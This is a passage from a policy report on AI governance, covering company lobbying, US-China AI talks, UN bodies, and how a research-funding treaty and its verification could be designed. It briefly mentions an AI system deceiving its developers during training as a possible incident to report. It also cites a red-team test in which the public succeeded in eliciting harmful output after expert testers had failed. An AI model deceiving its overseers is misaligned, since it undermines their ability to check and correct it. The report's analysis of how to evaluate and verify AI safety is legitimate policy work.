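The June draft offered safety rules in exchange for the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes independent audits of the largest developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would also have given the government's AI testing centre $300 million over three years. This suggests that the industry's wish for uniform rules can help secure public money for safety work, though the money and the audits would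 have expired unless Congress renewed them.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has also used the courts, suing over Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department sued too. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The sequence resembles New Zealand's delay over cigarette packets, though Colorado had other reasons to reconsider, including doubts about whether the original law was workable.

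In Europe, companies concentrated on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and nearly a thousand participants commented. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the largest developers got their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants had much less access. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the act itself.

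The European Commission published the code in July 2025 without a pause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refused must still obey the act and lose only an easier way to show that they do. A research treaty could likewise impose a legal duty and leave the details to a voluntary code.

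### The calls for rules in 2026

Calls for stronger AI rules, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, multiplied in 2026. Some of the most detailed calls came from the companies the rules would bind.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants rules modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold, and the government could block an unsafe release. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) says the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder reads the essay as favouring cooperation mainly between democracies, with export controls against autocracies.

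Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on international measures. Besides the embedded evaluators, it proposed industry coordination on the speed of progress and global cooperation, which could mean a treaty or just regular meetings.

OpenAI changed its position more. In August 2025, it warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer (OpenAI, 2025). Thirteen months later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. He wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). The company also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI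 Models*.

The request covers common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not back a particular federal bill. One of the California laws it endorsed creates a system for approving independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them. OpenAI asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December, but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law at the start of that month.

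OpenAI said that "compatible international standards will be necessary", The Business Times reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. In July, OpenAI had described American rules as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. Compatible standards would spare a company from meeting different rules in every country, but they do not require a treaty or a shared budget.

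Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a November essay that people would struggle to control AI systems that improve themselves without limits, and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as wanting the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. The demand for a law came from others, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, VOA reports.

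The leaders of two AI companies had earlier suggested international bodies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably require something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an international research body like CERN and an agency to monitor unsafe projects, but he did not offer Google's money for the research body.

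| Company | Binding national rules | International agreement | Paying into a common fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with power to block releases | Supports global cooperation; no treaty proposal found | No position found |
| OpenAI | Yes, for the most capable models | Supports compatible standards; suggested an inspection agency in 2023 | No position found |
| Google | No 2026 position found | Hassabis suggested a research body and a monitoring agency in 2025 | No position found |
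| Meta | No position found; Wang asks the industry to change course | No position found | No position found |
| Nvidia | No position found | No position found | No position found |
| SpaceXAI | No position found; sued over Colorado's law | No position found | No position found |

The last column covers regular payments under an agreed formula. Several of these companies have given to the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project, but they chose the amounts themselves. No government has proposed a fund with such payments in detail, so companies have had little reason to take a position. An empty cell therefore does not mean that a company would refuse.

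National rules may also suit the leading developers commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its call, and investors dislike uncertainty about future law. Both companies already carry out many of the tests they want to make compulsory. A commercial motive does not make their proposals wrong. DuPont also had one when it supported limits on CFCs, and its support still helped the treaty.

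### The case against binding rules

Many opponents of AI regulation fear that their country will lose ground to a rival. President Trump made this argument for overriding state laws, predicting that China would "easily catch us in the AI race" if the United States had 50 sets of rules. The worry is reasonable when one country acts alone but much weaker when a treaty binds the main competitors equally, although such a treaty would have to include China and detect cheating. If China stayed out, a research fund would do less damage than a limit on training models, because American companies would lose a small amount of money but could still train models freely.

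Regulation may also slow innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on the association's own assumptions, so it is close to a guess. But a company that must satisfy several regulators with different definitions of AI does have less time for its products, and a useful medical tool may reach patients later.

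Some critics close to the White House think that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to keep smaller competitors out. Philip Morris faced a similar accusation when it supported the 2009 law that gave American regulators power over cigarettes. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because restrictions on advertising would protect the best-known brand. OpenAI answers that rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict models that anyone can download. That would spare small companies the direct costs, but the large ones could still influence a testing standard to suit their own systems.

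This objection applies less to a research fund. A levy on the biggest developers would cost small ones nothing, and published safety methods would save them money. Companies would be more likely to capture the fund by influencing which research topics it chooses.

Rules written early can also be bad. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that when the Council of Europe consulted more than 200 participants in 2021, some from business and technical groups warned that rigid rules might not keep up with the technology. Their concern was reasonable, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. But a ban on new rules can be premature too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

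### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

Campaigners sometimes propose an Article 5.3 for AI, which would keep the companies away from the negotiators. The case for it is that AI companies have offered voluntary codes while opposing some laws, one has sued a state, and industry figures have spent millions to defeat a legislator. A treaty that set a levy or required access to models would give the companies a direct financial interest in its wording.

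Article 5.3, however, exists because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so health officials and manufacturers cannot both succeed. AI developers can make a good profit from a safe system. Their interests conflict with the public's on particular questions, such as how long to delay a release or how much to disclose. The developers also differ among themselves. Anthropic, for example, paid for a campaign network that fought one financed by OpenAI's president.

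Tobacco control also needs very little from the industry. Doctors can study smokers, and anyone can buy a cigarette and test it. AI safety researchers often need a model's internal workings, its training records and large amounts of computing power, most of which belong to AI companies. Many leading researchers also work for these companies. If a treaty barred everyone with an industry salary, its technical panels would lose some of the people best able to judge whether an inspection method would work, or whether a company was making excuses when it claimed the method wouldn't.

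Governments can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 the United Nations launched a commission on AI with more than 40 members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society groups and academics complained that they had no seats. The harm is limited because the commission cannot make rules, but the same membership would be much more dangerous in a body that set contributions to a research fund.

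### Expertise without a veto

A research treaty could give companies different roles at different stages.

| Stage | What companies could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the text | Submit published evidence and answer questions | Sit in national delegations or vote |
| Assessing technical claims | Nominate experts, who declare their interests | Hold a majority on a panel or approve its findings |
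| Carrying out the treaty | Supply models and data, and ask for trade secrets to be removed | Choose the evaluators or stop a report |

The Council of Europe used an arrangement close to the first row. Companies, campaigners and academics could speak, submit written comments and join working groups, but only member states could vote. Hoxtell still expects private-sector exemptions to limit the convention's effect. The United States, which also took part without a vote, pressed for rules that covered only governments' own use of AI, and European negotiators accepted looser wording to win wider participation. Denying companies a vote therefore does little if a powerful government shares their position.

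Disclosure would make such alliances easier to see. Each government could publish its delegates' employers, recent clients and shareholdings, and keep a public record of their meetings with companies during the talks. Making negotiators wait a year or two before taking jobs in the industry would give them less reason to favor a future employer. Governments could still agree with the companies, but voters would know who had lobbied them.

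Technical panels could mix company engineers with other experts, as the ozone treaty's panels do. AI has far fewer companies to draw on, so the rules would need to be stricter. On a panel of 15, for example, at most four members could work for frontier developers, and at most one for any single company. If the four disagreed with a finding, they could publish a dissent but not delay the report.

Negotiators should also settle the voting rule before they discuss anything that costs money, because countries will fight harder over the rule once they know what it would decide. They should be careful about closing meetings to the public. The tobacco conferences have at times excluded the public, including journalists, to keep the industry out. Private meetings in the plastics talks have excluded campaigners but not oil-producing governments. Public sessions with a register of everyone's affiliations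 would reveal more of the lobbying, and private talks could be reserved for security secrets.

Companies should have a separate legal duty to give approved researchers access to their models. If access is voluntary, companies can hint during the negotiations that a strict treaty would end it, which would amount to a veto.

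## Would the United States, China and other governments join?

The United States would probably not join a funded convention on AI safety research at present. China supports global rules but has not offered to pay for common research. European governments are more likely to join. A treaty could start without the United States and China, but it would then lack authority over most frontier AI companies. A narrow research agreement between the two countries may be easier to reach, and their talks in 2026 have done some of the preparation.

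### The American position

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

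A day later, back in Washington, he said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. It was still a change of position, since on 24 September he had said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

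Trump's two November remarks are compatible if he objects to international bodies more than to limits themselves. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already made that distinction. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

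A research fund does not regulate anyone, so Trump's words do not strictly rule one out. But a conference of the parties, a secretariat and assessed contributions would closely resemble the global governance that Kratsios rejects. The administration has withdrawn from several climate bodies, yet the United States still belongs to ITER and the Montreal Protocol. The administration might accept a shared research project with practical benefits, as long as no new body gained authority over American companies.

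### The Chinese position

Chinese officials support international rules and want countries to make them mainly through the United Nations. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this on 28 September and added that China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

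In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The organisation could supplement the UN's work or become the centre of a Chinese-led group whose research the United States would not trust.

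China has not welcomed calls for a slowdown. In September, reporters asked Guo about Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also argued for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Both responses were objections to holding China back, and they do not show that China would refuse a slowdown that applied equally to the United States and China.

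The same article quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. The two countries could cooperate on research that does not need the newest chips, including much of the work on verification.

### Europe and countries with little AI industry

Among the large potential members, the European Union is the most likely to join. It has its own binding AI rules and is the only party to have ratified the Council of Europe's convention. It can also join a research project as a single member, as it did with ITER. The regulators who enforce its AI Act need better ways to test models, so they could use the results immediately.

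Whether Britain would join is harder to predict. It runs one of the strongest AI safety institutes and started the Alignment Project, which already pays for research abroad. But at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration that China and the European Union supported. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A treaty limited to research might suit Britain better than a broad statement of principles, but Britain has cut its climate funding and could cut this funding too.

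Most countries have no frontier AI company and would pay very little under the UN scale. They have more to gain from training, computing time and a vote. At a UN summit in July 2026, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power over AI rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". Stokel-Walker reports that she first admitted that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Support from countries without frontier companies would give a convention legitimacy, but it could not replace money and models from the countries that have them.

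### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reports. They held the first round in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

After that visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for either country to contact the other about an AI incident. The announcement did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In earlier talks, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents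 that threaten national security. Those alerts would probably cover an AI system attacking a power grid, but perhaps not one that deceived its developers during training, although safety researchers might find the second kind of incident more useful to know about.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, says they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The United States had not released its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

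The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result in a television interview. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

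None of the published accounts mentions joint research or shared funding. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

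The talks have nevertheless raised questions that researchers could help answer. The two sides need a common definition of an incident, a way to report one without giving away secrets, and a test of whether a person controls a military system or merely approves what it recommends. Bucknall and colleagues judged such definitions to be among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together.

### What the UN's AI bodies can decide

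The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make binding rules, and both are limited to non-military uses of AI.

The panel's 40 experts review existing evidence and report every year. Their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. The panel could identify a neglected research problem, but it has no grants to award and no right to inspect companies. Shortly before the July 2026 meetings in Geneva, it warned that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act on it.

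The Global Dialogue brings governments and other participants together once a year. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027. Its chairs summarise the discussion, but governments do not have to act on it. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE told the Geneva summit that a treaty before the next dialogue would be "difficult". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

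The United States has resisted even these modest powers. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows that a large majority will support an advisory body, but it is weak evidence of how many would pay for one that funds research.

The ITU may offer a more practical opening through technical standards. It adopted a standard for testing general-purpose AI models in March 2025. In July 2026, its summit launched an international project, led by a Chinese state-backed academy, to develop testing tools based on that standard. Western governments could take part without ratifying a treaty, though Stokel-Walker warns that whoever writes a test helps decide what counts as safe.

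### How a few countries blocked a binding mandate

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have stalled because every government has a veto, as in the plastics talks. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

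Before the November meeting in Geneva, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. On 21 November the meeting agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without settling whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the campaigner Max Tegmark as complaining that governments had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

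If all 128 parties had voted under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough, and the supporters of binding rules had more than that.

The timing suggests that the United States was objecting to a legal mandate rather than to the principle behind it. A day before the talks ended, Bessent had praised a private understanding with China on a similar principle, that humans must be involved in military uses of AI. An AI research convention could meet the same resistance even if every government thought the research worthwhile.

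A voting rule would have produced a mandate, but it could not have made the United States or Russia ratify the resulting treaty. Supporters of a research convention would therefore have to decide whether they could proceed without those countries.

### Starting with the willing

Governments that wanted to ban landmines faced a similar problem in the 1990s. After talks under the same weapons convention produced only weak limits, they negotiated a separate treaty in 1997. More than 160 countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The United States has been the largest donor to mine clearance, so a country that rejects a treaty may still pay for work that supports the treaty's aims.

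The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging example. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The treaty may strengthen the view that nuclear weapons are unacceptable, but it has not eliminated any. A ban on dangerous AI training would have the same weakness if the United States and China stayed out.

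A research fund needs less from the countries that stay out. Under the formula for a $1 billion fund described earlier, Japan, Germany and Britain would together owe $166 million a year, more than the ozone fund's new contributions. A group can be worthwhile for its members without including everyone, as the example of five developers showed. But these three governments could not force American companies to give researchers access to their models, except perhaps by making access a condition of selling in the three countries.

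The United States is also forming groups of willing countries, for different purposes. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* (2026). Such a group could probably agree on safety research more easily than the whole UN. But if it excluded China by design, its inspection methods might be of little use in an agreement with China.

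The rule for when a treaty takes effect determines how much power reluctant countries have to delay it. The table applies four possible rules to a fund that uses the UN scale.

| Condition for starting | United States stays out | United States and China stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 countries ratify | Can start | Can start |
| Members owe at least 50% of the budget | Can start | Can start if most others join |
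| Members owe at least 75% of the budget | Can start if nearly all others join | Cannot start |
| Both countries must ratify | Cannot start | Cannot start |

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 shows the danger of requiring particular countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect. It named 44 countries that must all ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Signatories have nevertheless paid assessed contributions to a preparatory commission, which built a worldwide network of stations for detecting nuclear explosions. An AI convention could likewise create a commission to fund verification research before the convention takes effect.

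A rival's refusal to join weakens a research fund less than it weakens a limit on AI development. Negotiators could therefore let a funding protocol take effect with a few members, but require the leading AI powers to join before any protocol on limits takes effect.

### What members could get in return

A fund could publish its basic safety methods and still reserve computing time, training, votes and early access to sensitive findings for its members. These benefits would attract some governments more than others. For example, computing time could be valuable to a country with good researchers and few advanced chips, but it would matter much less to the United States, whose companies own enormous amounts of computing power.

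China might value the computing time more, but this is the benefit the United States would be least willing to share. American export rules now restrict renting advanced chips to Chinese users as well as selling them. A shared cluster using these chips would need an exception, and American officials would worry that Chinese researchers might use it to improve their own models. The fund could reduce that risk by running approved experiments itself and returning only the results, but that would make the offer less attractive to China.

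Information about Chinese systems is probably the better incentive for the United States. An inspection method that both countries trusted would help American officials judge what Chinese developers were doing. China would gain similar information about American developers, so neither government would need to treat joining as a favour to the other.

### A research protocol between two countries

The United States and the Soviet Union used joint research to help bring a nuclear treaty into force. In 1974 they agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, with new arrangements for checking compliance.

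An AI version could begin with small models that neither side considered secret. Each country would train one, declare how much computing power it had used, and let the other's engineers try to confirm the figure. The engineers would then repeat the exercise with one team trying to cheat. Each government could pay for its own part, so they would not need a common fund or have to negotiate how much each contributed.

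The American president could probably sign such a protocol as an executive agreement, without a two-thirds Senate vote, but Congress would still control the funding. The existing science agreement between the United States and China would not be enough, because when the two countries renewed it in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

A bilateral protocol would leave other countries without a say and could end as soon as relations worsened. The two governments could invite other countries to observe the tests, and could publish whatever was safe to release. If the methods worked, a wider convention could adopt them later.

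### How countries leave

Governments may be more willing to join a treaty if they know how they can leave. Finke examines this question for a treaty under which NATO members and China would cap the computing power used to train an AI system. Treaties of this kind usually let a single country withdraw after giving notice, and several require it to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its interests.

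| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, with a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months, citing extraordinary events | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three years | The United States has withdrawn twice |
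| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 12 months, citing extraordinary events; no exit during a war | Nobody has withdrawn |

Requiring a country to give a reason for withdrawing does little to keep it in a treaty. The United States cited terrorists and hostile states when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and no court had to approve that explanation. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many members still do not accept the withdrawal as valid, but their objections have not stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

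Finke recommends letting members withdraw from the AI treaty on four months' notice, because a country outside it might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would need to be free to respond in that time. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

Four months' notice would be far too short for a research fund. A team with a three-year grant could lose a fifth of its money before it had finished hiring. CERN's rule, under which a departing member keeps paying for one to two years, fits research much better. A convention that covered both subjects would need separate notice periods, and a country that left the convention must still be bound by the longer one. The simplest solution is to make each country liable for its share of grants the fund has already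 awarded, even after it leaves.

Finke also considers how a limit might end once it had served its purpose. Under the recommended plan, the treaty would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. One possible condition is enough progress in safety research. This would give governments that want faster AI development a reason to fund the research, since it could produce the evidence needed to raise the limit.

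### Checking payments and checking limits

A funding duty is much easier to verify than a limit on development, although the difficulty depends on how members are allowed to pay.

| Duty | Evidence needed | Likely form of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cash into a fund | The fund's bank records | Paying late or not at all |
| Spend a set amount at home | Audited budgets and a common definition of safety research | Relabelling other research |
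| Supply computing power | Records of what researchers actually used | Providing old chips or very little time |
| Keep training below a limit | The location and use of large numbers of chips | A secret training run, or one divided among several sites |

The last duty is so difficult because inspectors would need to notice one large training run among the ordinary work of a very large number of chips. Suppose a treaty limited training to 10²⁵ operations and each advanced chip could perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run that reached the limit would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. At the earlier assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $17 million.

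Finke describes one proposal in which each member would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. This would make enforcement much stronger, but governments would have to trust a rival with the power to shut down some of their most valuable equipment, and Finke does not assume that they would.

Deciding when it is safe to relax a limit may be harder still. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result to relax a treaty's limit would have done so too early.

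### Slow treaties and fast technology

Finke cites an estimate that leading American models are about seven months ahead of China's best. The two-year extension of the autonomous-weapons talks is more than three times as long. If the gap stays the same, developers in both countries will have passed today's best models well before those talks end.

Bilateral talks can move faster. The United States and China announced an incident channel about four months after agreeing to hold an AI dialogue, and Trump promised guardrails eight weeks after ruling them out, though he could reverse himself just as quickly. The two countries moved fast partly because their agreements contained so little detail, and a real inspection system would take much longer to design.

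Governments could do some of the work of developing and testing inspection methods before they agree on a treaty. If a serious AI incident then made the United States and China willing to accept limits, a tested method would help negotiators much more than a proposal to develop one.

The current American position may also affect whether talks begin more than whether the United States ratifies a convention. Trump has about two years left in office, and the ozone treaties took nearly four years to produce binding limits. A convention on that schedule would not take full effect until after he left, so its supporters need to consider what the next administration might accept as well as what this one has rejected.
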